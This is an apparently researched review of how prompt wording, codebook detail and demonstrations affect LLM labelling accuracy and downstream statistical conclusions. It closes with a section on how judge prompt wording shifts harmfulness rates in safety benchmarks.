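The evidence on size and training is mixed. In the separator experiment, Llama-3.1-70B was no more stable overall than the 8B version. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that commercial frontier models lost about as much accuracy as open-weight ones when the prompt changed, although the commercial models scored higher on average. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that instruction tuning raises average performance but leaves most of the sensitivity in place.

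*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 open models and reached a more favourable conclusion. Within a model family, larger models and instruction-tuned models were less sensitive to prompt changes. Including demonstrations in the prompt also reduced sensitivity, and for most models the first demonstration reduced it most. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, were more sensitive than models that use all of it, even when the number of active parameters was similar.

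The disagreement may come partly from what they measured. Qin and colleagues did not simply count changed answers. They masked different combinations of words in a question to work out how much each combination contributed to the model's answer, then compared these contributions under two versions of the template. If a contribution is a under one version and b under the other, its instability is

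|a − b| / ((|a| + |b|) / 2),

which ranges from 0 for no change to 2 when the sign reverses. In one example, the question asks which animal does not lay eggs, and the template changes "Answers" to "ANSWERS". The contribution of "lay" and "eggs" together hardly moved, from 0.62 to 0.61, which gives an instability of 0.03. The contribution of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" together went from 0.52 to −0.06, which gives 2.

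The average instability ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B, so it was high even in the most stable model. Most of the important contributions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. This instability isn't a classification error, but models with more of it also gave less consistent answers. The method relies on sentences with missing words, which are rare in practice, so it may exaggerate how unstable the models are on complete texts.

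Neither *Brittlebench* nor this experiment tests a full codebook with detailed definitions, so Çelebi and Penczynski's results for GPT 5.4 could still hold for such prompts. But researchers can't assume a frontier model will be stable with every prompt.

### A mathematical account

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, try to explain why two prompts with the same meaning can lead to different answers. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for the two prompts, Δh the difference between them, and P(y) the probability of a particular next token. If the states are close together, calculus gives the approximation

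log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀) ≈ g · Δh,

where g is the gradient, which describes how quickly the log probability changes as the hidden state changes. The size of this product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so

|log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖, approximately.

If g has length 0.1 and the hidden states are 5 apart, the limit is 0.5, and the two probabilities can differ by a factor of at most about 1.6. With the same g and states 70 apart, the limit is 7, and the factor can reach about 1,100.

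Liu and Chu measured these quantities in 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to compensate, so the limit rose. An image classifier, by contrast, brought pictures of the same kind closer together through much of the network. Liu and Chu think language models are sensitive to how a prompt is written because they don't group equivalent prompts in this way.

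They then copied the hidden state from one prompt into the model's processing of the other. For Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge, the average gap in the log probability of the right answer was 2.49 without copying, a factor of 12. Copying the state a quarter of the way through the network reduced the gap to 1.66, and copying it three-quarters of the way through reduced it to 0.73, a factor of about 2. This supports the idea that the distance between states matters, but some reduction is expected because a later copy leaves fewer layers in which the two calculations can diverge.

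In most of the tests, typing errors shifted the hidden states most, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by paraphrases. It is therefore worth checking a template for typing errors. It is less clear whether changing the order of words matters more than replacing them, because the results in the main text and the appendix conflict.

The theory has three weaknesses as an explanation of why labels change. Its approximation holds only when the hidden states are close, but the main finding is that they move far apart. A high upper limit also allows a large difference without causing one. Most importantly, the theory concerns the probability of one token, while a label depends on which token is most likely. A template that makes every answer letter ten times as likely changes the log probabilities a lot without changing the chosen answer.

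That may also be why Liu and Chu found that the template usually explained more of the variation in the model's raw output scores than the question did. Some of their 12 templates end with "Answer:" and others end with the options, so the templates probably differ in how strongly they lead the model to produce a letter at all.

To connect their limit to actual answers, they compared it with a score for how often a model gets a question right under one template and wrong under another. The limit and the score rose together within each model family, but two or three models per family are too few to establish a trend.

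## How can the effect of the template be separated from the effect of the examples?

Demonstrations are usually part of the fixed text around each item, so measuring their effect requires varying them separately from the definitions, rules and background. Many experiments change both at once, as He and colleagues did with their richest codebook for political events.

The two kinds of content also overlap. Codebook entries often contain examples, as do the ones Mishra and colleagues used. Besides illustrating a category, a demonstration such as "I'm putting in all 10 this round", labelled "promise", can teach a model that "promise" is an allowed label, that the answer should be a bare category name, and that the messages are short and informal. In *Teach Better or Show Smarter?*, Wan, Sun and colleagues (2024) had language models rewrite instructions automatically. They found that the improved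 instructions could contain examples, which contributed more to performance than the rest of the text.

### Demonstrations with wrong labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to separate the effects of a demonstration's text and its label in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They gave six language models prompts with 16 demonstrations, keeping the text but replacing the correct labels with random ones. Performance fell by only 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

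Random labels are still right half the time when there are two categories, so Min and colleagues also tried demonstrations in which every label was wrong. In three of four combinations of model and task type, these demonstrations kept 92–100% of the benefit of correct ones. In the fourth, performance dropped by nearly 10%.

Other changes did more harm. Taking the example texts from an unrelated source usually lowered performance by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. The demonstrations therefore seem to have helped mainly by showing what the texts looked like and which labels were available. The prompts contained little else, so the models had few other sources of this information.

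Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) replied in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* that correct labels do matter, and that the template and the size of the model affect how much wrong labels hurt performance. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) also found that LLaMA and Falcon models usually performed significantly worse with reversed labels, at least on tasks where they did better than guessing when given correct labels.

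Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, explain much of the disagreement. They reversed every label, so that positive film reviews were labelled negative and vice versa, and scored the answers against the correct labels. The average accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. A model that followed the reversed labels perfectly would have scored 9.7%. Small models hardly changed their answers, and the original GPT-3 models fell to about chance but never clearly below it. GPT-3 was the largest model that Min and colleagues tested, so their models may have been too weak to learn a reversed rule. Min and colleagues also used 16 demonstrations in total, whereas Wei and colleagues used 16 per category.

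Instruction tuning made Google's PaLM models better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" but worse at following reversed labels. With reversed labels, the tuned versions' accuracy never fell below chance, while an untuned version's fell to 31%. Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning strengthens a model's reliance on familiar meanings more than its ability to learn from demonstrations. This can't be true of every model, because text-davinci-002 belongs to an instruction-tuned family and still reversed most of its answers.

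### Four prompts instead of two

Researchers with a full codebook want to know whether demonstrations are still worth adding, and whether they would need the codebook if they had demonstrations. Finding out requires comparing four prompts, one with only template detail, one with only demonstrations, one with both and one with neither. Çelebi and Penczynski tested all four as part of their experiment on codebooks. They kept the instructions about the labels and answer format the same in each prompt, so demonstrations could not have an advantage just from revealing the labels or format.

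The table shows GPT 5.4's accuracy in per cent. The demonstrations-only figures are the minimal prompt's accuracy plus the gain that Çelebi and Penczynski report.

| Task | Demonstrations | Neither | Detail only | Demonstrations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises | 21 | 73.2 | 74.2 | 89.8 | 88.2 |
| Voting game | 13 | 47.4 | 81.3 | 84.8 | 84.0 |
| Coordination games | 5 | 49.6 | 81.0 | 70.0 | 81.7 |

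In the voting game, adding the detail first raises accuracy by 33.9 points, and then adding the demonstrations raises it by about 2.6 more. Adding the demonstrations first raises accuracy by 37.4 points, and then adding the detail lowers it by 0.8, which is about four of the 493 messages and could easily be noise. Both orders end with the same prompt and the same accuracy, but a researcher who added the detail first might conclude that demonstrations are hardly worth including, while one who added the demonstrations first might conclude that the codebook is useless.

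The interaction term measures how much the value of one part depends on the other:

interaction = both − detail only − demonstrations only + neither

= 84.0 − 81.3 − 84.8 + 47.4 = −34.7.

The detail thus adds 34.7 points less when the prompt already has demonstrations, and the demonstrations add 34.7 points less when the prompt already has the detail. This negative interaction means that the two partly replace each other. An arithmetic example from *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows why. A model could learn what to do from the instruction "Please add the two numbers" or from the examples 1 + 2 → 3 and 4 + 5 → 9, and once it has one, the other adds little.

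Some of the −34.7 is unavoidable, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. If the two gains had simply added up, accuracy would have been 118.7%. Odds don't have this limit. The detail multiplied the odds of a right answer by 4.8 and the demonstrations multiplied them by 6.2, so if both effects had applied in full, the odds would have been

0.90 × 4.8 × 6.2 ≈ 27 to 1, or about 96%.

The actual figure was 84.0%, so the limit of 100% isn't the whole explanation, but there could be a lower ceiling. If about 15% of the messages are too ambiguous for GPT 5.4 to match the annotators, any two good prompts would score around 85%, even if they contained different information. Repeating the comparison with fewer demonstrations would bring the scores further below such a ceiling, leaving more room for a difference between the prompts to show.

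### Why the average is a convention

One way to get a single figure for each part is to average its gain over the two orders. In the voting game, this gives

detail: (33.9 − 0.8) / 2 ≈ 16.6 points

demonstrations: (37.4 + 2.6) / 2 = 20.0 points.

The total gain of 36.6 points can be split between the template and the examples using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the people who produced it. This is a reasonable way to share credit because it treats both parts alike and their shares add up to the whole gain.

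But adding the detail raised accuracy by 33.9 points without demonstrations and lowered it by 0.8 points with them, so no prompt in the experiment gained the average of 16.6 points. Averaging gives the two orders equal weight, a choice the experiment doesn't justify. A team that already has a full codebook and is deciding whether to add demonstrations needs the 2.6-point figure, and the average over both orders would mislead it.

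### The other tasks

For promises, it hardly matters whether the detail or the demonstrations are added first. The demonstrations added 16.6 points without the detail and 14.0 with it. The detail added 1.0 point without the demonstrations and subtracted 1.6 with them, so the interaction is only −2.6 points. This fits the earlier evidence that many of the codebook's finer rules about promises appear only in its examples.

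In the coordination games, the detail kept more of its value. It added 31.4 points on its own and 11.6 after the demonstrations. The demonstrations added 20.4 points on their own and an insignificant 0.7 after the detail. The prompt with both parts did best, but the interaction was −19.7, meaning that each part added less when the other was present. Wan and colleagues report a synergy between instructions and examples because improving both did better than spending a similar computing budget on one. That comparison doesn't show that each part makes the other more useful either. They also found that well-chosen examples with a plain instruction beat an optimised instruction with random examples. Their tasks were mostly reasoning problems, and the examples included the model's own worked steps, so the result may not carry over to labelling.

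The comparison between tasks is seriously confounded because each codebook supplied a different number of examples: 10.5 per category for promises, 3.25 for the voting game and 1.25 for the coordination games. The gains from adding demonstrations to the full text (14.0, 2.6 and 0.7 points) fall in the same order, though three tasks would do so by chance one time in six. Çelebi and Penczynski acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the number of examples from that of the nature of the task.

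They also write that the pattern holds for all four models, but their accuracy figures don't fully support this. Qwen 3.5 397B gained 0.6 points from demonstrations in the voting game and 3.2 in the coordination games, although the coordination games had fewer examples. GPT 5.4-nano gained 8.1 points in the voting game and 7.7 on promises. Running the promise task with only three or five of its 21 examples would be a simple way to test how much the number of examples matters.

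Mishra and colleagues' results provide another four-cell comparison, on almost 4,500 reports from the political violence data. For each report, a program picked the 20 most similar examples from the training data. The table shows weighted F1.

| Model | Names only | Codebook | Names and demonstrations | Codebook and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.449 | 0.548 | 0.757 | 0.774 |
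| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.591 | 0.704 | 0.808 | 0.806 |

The codebook raised F1 by 0.10 for Mistral and 0.11 for Llama when the prompt had no demonstrations. With demonstrations, it raised Mistral's score by only 0.017 and made no significant difference to Llama's. The interaction is again negative, at −0.08 for Mistral and −0.12 for Llama. On the other two datasets, adding the codebook to a prompt with demonstrations significantly lowered Llama's test score, by 0.051 on protests and 0.031 on party platforms.

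Examples don't always move a model in the right direction, though. In *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (2025), a model rated the political position of sentences on social and economic issues. Technical definitions moved its answers slightly towards the experts' on both, by an average of 0.011 and 0.016 on the paper's measure. Five examples had larger effects, moving the answers towards the experts' on social issues (0.062) but away from them on economic ones (−0.072).

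### When definitions and demonstrations disagree

The four-cell design shows how much each part improves accuracy, but not which part the model follows, because both normally support the same label. Mishra and colleagues therefore tested prompts in which the two parts support different labels. Their earlier swap test used no demonstrations and moved definitions to other category names. In a second experiment, they swapped two categories' names in the definitions, in the demonstration labels, in both or in neither, and kept the demonstration texts and their order the same.

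The two categories in the violence data were assassination and terrorism. The table shows weighted F1 on the test set, and each row is scored against the definitions in that row's prompt.

| Definitions | Demonstration labels | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.774 | 0.806 |
| Original | Exchanged | 0.455 | 0.430 |
| Exchanged | Original | 0.370 | 0.392 |
| Exchanged | Exchanged | 0.739 | 0.793 |

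The scores are high when the demonstrations agree with the definitions and low when they don't. By comparison, it makes little difference whether the names have their usual meanings.

The third and fourth rows differ only in the labels on the demonstrations. Changing these labels to match the exchanged definitions raised F1 by 0.369 for Mistral and 0.401 for Llama. Across all three datasets and both models, the gain ranged from 0.114 to 0.401. It was smallest on party platforms, where only about 18% of the sentences belonged to the two exchanged categories, so the change should not have affected most answers.

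This comparison isolates the effect of the demonstration labels, since everything else in the prompt stays the same. It doesn't show that the model followed the definitions in the fourth row, because the exchanged demonstrations might have produced the same answers without the definitions. Checking that would require scoring the prompt with exchanged demonstrations and no definitions against the exchanged labels, but Mishra and colleagues score it only against the original labels.

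The table shows how often a model changed its classification after the demonstrations were exchanged. Of the texts that the model had placed in one of the two categories, it gives the percentage that moved to the other.

| Dataset | Mistral, no codebook | Mistral, original codebook | Llama, no codebook | Llama, original codebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party platforms | 45 | 26 | 71 | 9 |
| Protest events | 64 | 44 | 69 | 20 |
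| Political violence | 70 | 65 | 89 | 79 |

The original codebook protected Llama well against misleading labels on the party platform and protest data, but hardly at all on the violence data. The number of demonstrations may be part of the reason, since there were 8 for party platforms, 10 for protests and 20 for violence. The violence demonstrations were also more often consistent with each other. The codebook prompts also listed the allowed labels, while the prompts without a codebook did not, so the definitions may not account for all of the protection.

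Demonstrations with old labels can also stop a model from following a revised codebook. Without demonstrations, Llama scored 0.562 against the exchanged definitions in the violence data. Adding demonstrations with the original labels lowered this to 0.392. When Mishra and colleagues moved all twelve definitions, Mistral scored 0.025 with the original demonstration labels and 0.704 with labels changed to match. A team that revises a category should therefore relabel its demonstrations before using them again.

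### A vote among the nearest examples

Similar examples raised Mistral's F1 from 0.548 to 0.774 on the violence data and from 0.404 to 0.551 on party platforms, when the prompt already had the codebook. To see how much of this gain required a language model, Mishra and colleagues took the same retrieved examples and simply chose their most common label, a method called k-nearest-neighbour classification. It scored 0.760 and 0.515. On the violence data, the vote therefore recovered

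(0.760 − 0.548) / (0.774 − 0.548) ≈ 0.94

of the gain (93% in the paper, which presumably used unrounded scores). On party platforms it recovered 75%. Including the development sets, the range is 74–93%.

This range applies only to Mistral, although the abstract presents it as a general result. The same calculation for Llama-3.3-70B gives about 55% on the violence test set and 35% on party platforms. The vote's scores are the same in the calculations for both models because it uses no language model. Llama did better than Mistral both with the codebook alone and with the examples, which leaves less that the vote can account for.

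A high percentage also doesn't prove that the model was counting labels. When all the retrieved examples for a party-platform sentence had the same label, the vote was right 93.8% of the time, compared with 89.2% for Llama and 83.1% for Mistral. When the two leading labels had nearly equal support, the vote was right only 28.9% of the time, compared with 49.2% for Llama and 47.6% for Mistral. The models evidently used something besides the most common label, which made them less accurate than the vote in the first case and more accurate in the second.

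A single close match could also mislead them. The reference label for the sentence "As the economy improves, Plaid Cymru believes that everyone should benefit" is "market regulation". Of the eight retrieved examples, only the fourth most similar had that label. Mistral answered "economic growth", the label of the most similar example.

Much of the benefit comes from choosing similar examples. On the violence data, 20 random examples raised Mistral's score only to 0.635, less than half the gain from similar ones. On party platforms, random examples brought no gain. Excluding examples from the same party's manifesto cut the gain there from 0.147 to 0.079. Researchers who label documents from a party or source that isn't in their examples should expect a smaller improvement than they see in tests on familiar sources.

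### Choice, order and layout

Even a good four-cell experiment usually tests one set of examples in one order. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) studies the number and choice of examples but leaves their order for later work. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tried to separate the effects of choice and order by testing ten sets of examples in ten orders each, on 15 models. The standard deviation of accuracy was 1.97 points when only the order changed and 2.25 points when only the set changed. For GPT-5 nano, order mattered slightly more than choice (2.34 against 1.98).

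These figures don't show that choice and order are equally important in themselves. One can write the accuracy with set i in order j as

accuracy = average + set effect + order effect + interaction.

The variation between orders and the variation between sets both include the interaction between order and set, in addition to the order or set effect itself. An order that suits one set but not another adds to both figures and brings them closer together, as does random variation between runs. The ten-by-ten grid would allow the effects to be calculated separately, but distinguishing the interaction from noise would require repeated runs.

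Li, Wang and colleagues also looked for good example orders by trying many on labelled texts. About 250 texts were enough to find an order close to the best. The gain was specific to the dataset, since the best order for one set of mathematics problems did no better than average on another.

Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024), in *Mind Your Format*, varied the template and the method of choosing examples together on four classification datasets. Their templates combined different separators and short phrases such as "Topic:" or "It is about". Averaged over templates, two methods more elaborate than random selection often did worse than it. One of the two improved the average in most cases, but its results still depended heavily on the template. An improvement that a researcher attributes to better examples might therefore come from a template that happened to suit them.

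The best template also changed with the setting. Voronov and colleagues listed the ten best of 30 templates in each setting, then scored the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of templates on both by the number on either. Two random lists of ten would share about three templates, for a score of about 0.2. Only a few pairs of models scored above 0.5, which requires at least seven shared templates. Adding demonstrations could also change which templates were best, even when the method of choosing demonstrations stayed the same.

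Their own measure of sensitivity to templates partly reflects the choice of examples, because the standard deviations in their main results cover 30 runs, with ten templates for each of three sets of examples. The templates also contained no definitions, and most of the models date from 2023 or earlier. A detailed codebook and a current model would probably reduce the effect of layout, as they did in Çelebi and Penczynski's tests.

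When the software provides label probabilities, averaging them over several templates is a simple remedy. With five templates, Llama 2 70B's accuracy on film reviews rose from 83% to 95%, and its standard deviation fell from 14 points to 1. This method requires five requests for every text.

A researcher who wants to compare definitions with demonstrations can vary the choice and order of the demonstrations with fairly few requests. Five sets of demonstrations, each in two orders, make ten versions. Testing these and a prompt without demonstrations at two levels of template detail takes 22 prompts, or 11,000 requests for 500 texts. At each level of detail, the average over the ten versions is more reliable than the result from a single set, and the spread between them shows how much a single set's result could be due to chance. Repeating everything in a second layout would double the number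 of requests.

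## How do prompt choices affect conclusions drawn from the labels?

Researchers usually analyze labels in aggregate. They count the labels to estimate how common a category is, compare the counts between groups, or use the labels in a regression (a statistical model of how an outcome varies with other variables). Two prompts with the same accuracy can produce different results in these analyses.

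Suppose that 300 of 1,000 chat messages are promises, and a researcher tries a strict prompt and a lenient one.

| | Strict prompt | Lenient prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Promises missed (of 300) | 80 | 20 |
| Other messages labelled as promises (of 700) | 20 | 80 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Estimated share of promises | 24% | 36% |

The true share is 30%, and both estimates miss it by six points, in opposite directions. In general,

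estimated share = true share + (false alarms − misses) / number of texts.

Misses and false alarms both lower accuracy, but they offset each other in the estimate. A prompt that produced 100 of each would be only 80% accurate but would still give an estimate of exactly 30%. Anything that shifts the decision threshold therefore changes the count, as the broad and narrow definitions of online abuse did.

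### Errors that differ between groups

A comparison between two groups is safer than a count if the model makes errors at the same rates in both. The measured difference is then

(recall − false-alarm rate) × true difference.

For the lenient prompt, the first factor is 0.93 − 0.11 = 0.82, so a true gap of 20 points would appear as a gap of about 16. With the strict prompt, it would appear as about 14. Both estimates are too small but have the correct sign.

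Errors are more dangerous when they are spread unevenly across the groups being compared. Imagine that the 1,000 messages come from two versions of the game, with 500 messages and 150 promises in each. Players in the second version make more suggestions such as "we should all put in 10", and with the lenient prompt the model mistakes some of these for promises. If 20 of its 80 false alarms fall in the first version and 60 in the second, and it misses ten promises in each, it labels 160 messages as promises in the first (32%) and 200 in the second (40%). A standard test of this difference gives p ≈ 0.008, even though both versions contain the same number of promises. If the strict prompt's errors are spread evenly, its labels show no difference between the versions.

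Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated the same problem with 10,000 patient records, where the task was to spot a reaction to a drug. The drug's true effect was 1.0 on the regression's scale. The least accurate annotator, with 85% accuracy and random errors, produced the closest estimate, 0.62. An annotator with 93.6% accuracy, whose misses were concentrated among treated patients, produced 0.37, and one with 93.8% accuracy, whose misses were concentrated among untreated patients, produced 1.43.

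They also rescored pupils' essays from a published trial of a literacy programme. Human graders' scores had given an effect of 0.44, while scores from eight language models gave effects between 0.19 and 0.35. Gpt-oss-120b's scores correlated best with the human ones (0.73), but Gemma-3-27B's, with a correlation of 0.65, gave the largest effect. Agreement with human graders was therefore a poor predictor of which model would come closest to the original result. This comparison varied the model, not the prompt.

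### How often a plausible set-up gives the wrong conclusion

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this risk in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets, including party manifestos, tweets and survey answers, and had 18 models label the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. About half the groupings came from information in the original data, and the rest from keywords, such as whether a tweet mentions Trump.

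For each hypothesis, they ran one regression with the human labels and one with the labels from each combination of model and prompt. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels showed a significant effect where the human labels showed none, missed an effect the human labels showed, or reversed its direction. The table gives the rates in per cent.

| Source of labels | False effect | Missed effect | Reversed effect | Overall risk |
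|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.8 | 59.1 | 15.7 | 50.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 25.7 | 32.4 | 5.0 | 31.6 |
| GPT-4o | 26.3 | 31.7 | 4.3 | 31.2 |
| Random labels | 8.0 | 93.0 | 4.3 | 52.6 |

The overall risk is the sum of the three rates divided by two, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real effect. Readers could easily misread it without the last row, which shows that labels chosen at random have an overall risk of only 52.6%. The smallest Llama model did hardly better.

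The larger models missed and reversed far fewer effects, but their labels produced just as many false ones. The false-effect rate stayed near 26%, about five times the rate that a test at the usual 5% level should produce. Random labels rarely produce false effects because their errors are unrelated to the groups, so the models' errors must often have differed between groups, as in the example with the two versions of the game.

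Baumann and colleagues found that highly accurate labels could still lead to wrong conclusions. In one task, some cases had a weighted F1 of 0.93 but a 50% risk of a wrong conclusion. Results close to the significance threshold were the least reliable, with error rates approaching 70%. These errors are partly unavoidable, because changing a few labels can move a p-value from 0.04 to 0.06, and few researchers would regard those as opposite findings.

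Baumann and colleagues also estimated which factors best predicted a wrong conclusion. The largest share of the explained variation, 56.6%, came from whether the human labels showed a significant effect. The task accounted for 20.8%, distance from the significance threshold for 10.2%, the F1 score for 7.7% and the choice of model for 2.5%. Using demonstrations accounted for 0.1%, and using a detailed prompt for 0.01%.

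The last two figures don't establish that prompt design matters little. All the factors together explained only 15% of the variation. The analysis also included the F1 score, so if a better prompt lowers the risk by raising F1, it attributes the reduction to F1 rather than to the prompt. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge this, and they still recommend detailed prompts with demonstrations. The analysis recorded whether a prompt was detailed but not how it was worded, so it can't show how paraphrasing a prompt affects the risk.

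### Picking the prompt that gives the wanted result

The 31% risk applies to an honest researcher who picks one reasonable set-up and keeps it. Someone who tries many set-ups and reports the most convenient result can reach a wrong conclusion much more often. For 94.4% of the hypotheses without a real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant effect. Where there was a real effect, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%.

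These rates are high partly because there were at least 90 combinations to choose from. With a 5% false-positive rate, 90 independent tests would produce at least one false effect 99% of the time (1 − 0.95⁹⁰). The tests were not independent, because they used the same texts, but the number of attempts clearly matters. With only the seven best models, the rate of possible false effects fell to 69.7%. In the abstract, the rates are attributed to "just a handful of prompt paraphrases", but the figures pool prompts and models, so rewording the prompt for a single model would give fewer chances to find a false effect.

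Readers can't tell from the labels whether a researcher chose the prompt honestly or to get a particular result. If the researcher chooses the prompt for its accuracy on a labelled sample before anyone runs the main regression, the result can't influence the choice. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the models and prompts in advance and reporting the results from all of them. This also helps honest researchers, because a finding that holds under only two of ten reasonable prompts needs another look before publication.

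### Agreement with people is a different test

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, reach a much more favourable conclusion about model labels. They took binary labelling tasks from 14 political science studies and had 13 models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5, label 100 texts from each. The three researchers, all doctoral students, labelled the same texts with the same codebooks, without training or discussion.

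Nakamura and colleagues split the studies into two groups of seven according to how well the human annotators agreed with each other. In the group with higher agreement, Krippendorff's alpha between humans averaged 0.61, and alpha between the humans and each model except Mistral 7B ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. In the other group, alpha between humans was only 0.28, and the same models scored 0.29 to 0.44 with the humans. They conclude that annotation quality alone gives little reason to prefer human annotators.

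Much of the models' disagreement with humans was on texts that the humans also disagreed about. The models agreed with the third human 81–89% of the time when the other two humans agreed on a text, but only about 65% of the time when those two disagreed. In one study, a clearer codebook raised agreement between the humans from about 0.27 to 0.64. It also improved most recent models, though Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse with it.

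This experiment compared labels but did not test whether the published findings would still hold. Yang, Wang, Zhou and Xu (2025) tested this in *Data annotation with large language models* by relabelling the data from 14 political science studies with 15 models. The new labels changed the original conclusion 37% of the time, which is close to Baumann and colleagues' figure. However, some of the original labels came from older trained classifiers, which may have been wrong themselves.

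Both sets of results can be correct. Agreement is an average over texts, so the same level of agreement can leave a regression's results unchanged or make them badly wrong, depending on which texts the disagreements occur in. Nakamura and colleagues argue that errors cluster in particular kinds of text, which can bias a regression if those texts are more common in one group.

Baumann and colleagues dropped the texts on which annotators disagreed and took the remaining labels as the truth, so every changed conclusion counted against the model, whereas Nakamura and colleagues kept disputed texts and used the disagreement between people as the benchmark. Baumann and colleagues did not rerun the regressions with labels from a second human team, so some of the 31% might also occur when one human team replaces another. They also used older models, the best of which was GPT-4o.

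Even if a model agrees with people as well as they agree with each other, its errors could still bias a regression more than theirs would. A model given a single prompt applies one reading of an ambiguous rule to every text, while three annotators who share the work apply three different readings, whose effects may partly cancel out. Labelling more texts with the same prompt makes the estimate look more precise without reducing the bias.

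### Correcting an estimate with a random sample

A researcher can remove this bias by having people label a random sample of the texts and measuring how far the model is off. For the share of a category,

corrected share = average model label in all texts + average of (human label − model label) in the sample.

Suppose that with the lenient prompt, the model labels 36% of 10,000 messages as promises. People then label a random sample of 500 messages and find 40 false alarms and 10 misses. The correction is (10 − 40) / 500 = −0.06, so the corrected share is 30%. With the strict prompt, the model would label about 24% as promises, and the correction would be about +6 points.

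To use the same idea in a regression, one corrects each label separately:

corrected label = model label + (S / π) × (human label − model label),

where S is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that a text entered the sample. Here π is 0.05, so the formula multiplies each error found in the sample by 20. A false alarm gets the value 1 − 20 = −19, and a miss gets 20. These values are meaningless for a single message, but each error in the sample stands in for about 20 in the whole set, so they are right on average. Design-based supervised learning (DSL), a method developed by Egami and colleagues, enters corrected labels of this kind into the regression.

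The model's labels cancel out on average, so the correction works for any prompt, however biased, and the choice of prompt affects only the precision of the estimate. In the example, the corrected share has a standard error of about 1.4 points, compared with 2.0 points for the 500 human labels alone. Using the model's labels therefore improves precision about as much as adding 500 human labels would. The uncorrected 36% is wrong, even though its standard error would be only 0.5 points.

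The model can also make the estimate less precise. If only 5% of messages were promises and the model mislabelled 10%, the corrected share would be less certain than one from the human sample alone, because the model's errors would vary more than the thing being measured. This may be one reason human labels alone did so well for Baumann and colleagues. With 1,000 human labels, the overall risk was about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used model labels. Corrections such as DSL greatly reduced false effects, but they raised the rate of missed or reversed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing human and model labels.

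Sources disagree on how many human labels this takes. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests labeling 5–10% of the texts, while Yang, Wang, Zhou and Xu say DSL requires 600 to 1,000 labels. The number matters more than the percentage, since 5% of 2,000 texts is only 100, too few to correct anything but a large bias with confidence. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that keeping the model's probability for each category, not just the winning label, can make the correction more efficient with the same human labels. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, recover much of the lost precision by combining several open-weight models.

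The sample must be random, or at least drawn with known probabilities. A researcher who checks only the doubtful cases and applies the simple formula will get the wrong correction. The method also assumes that the human label is right. When a codebook allows two readings, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range, counting all ambiguous texts first as outside the category and then as inside it. If 27% of messages are clearly promises and 6% could go either way, the share of promises is between 27% and 33%.

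### Grading prompts in evaluations of AI models

Safety researchers often use one language model, called a judge, to grade another model's replies. This is also text classification. The categories may be "harmful" and "not harmful", the grading rubric is the codebook, and the published result is a count.

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' replies to 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a widely used safety test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded the same replies with 12 prompts that all used the same definition of harm. The prompts varied in whether they gave the judge an expert persona and whether they had it assess each claim separately or the reply as a whole. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings. The table shows the share of replies graded harmful.

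| Model graded | Lowest and highest rate (%) | Largest gap from rewording alone (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3–37.5 | 20.1 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9–26.6 | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8–21.9 | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9–17.7 | 10.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0–4.2 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2–5.2 | 2.1 |

Rewording the prompt affected the rate more than the type of prompt did. The average rate was 11.4% with an expert persona and 12.9% without one, a small difference compared with most of the gaps in the last column. These surface changes in wording had a much larger effect than paraphrasing a full codebook had on GPT 5.4's accuracy. But Zhang measured a count, which changes with the judge's threshold even if accuracy stays the same.

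Prompt wording affected the order of models with similar rates of harmful replies, but not large differences between models. DeepSeek V3 ranked worst under every prompt. The judge labeled more replies harmful from GLM-5 than from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with one wording (7.9% against 5.8%), but fewer with another (15.0% against 16.8%).

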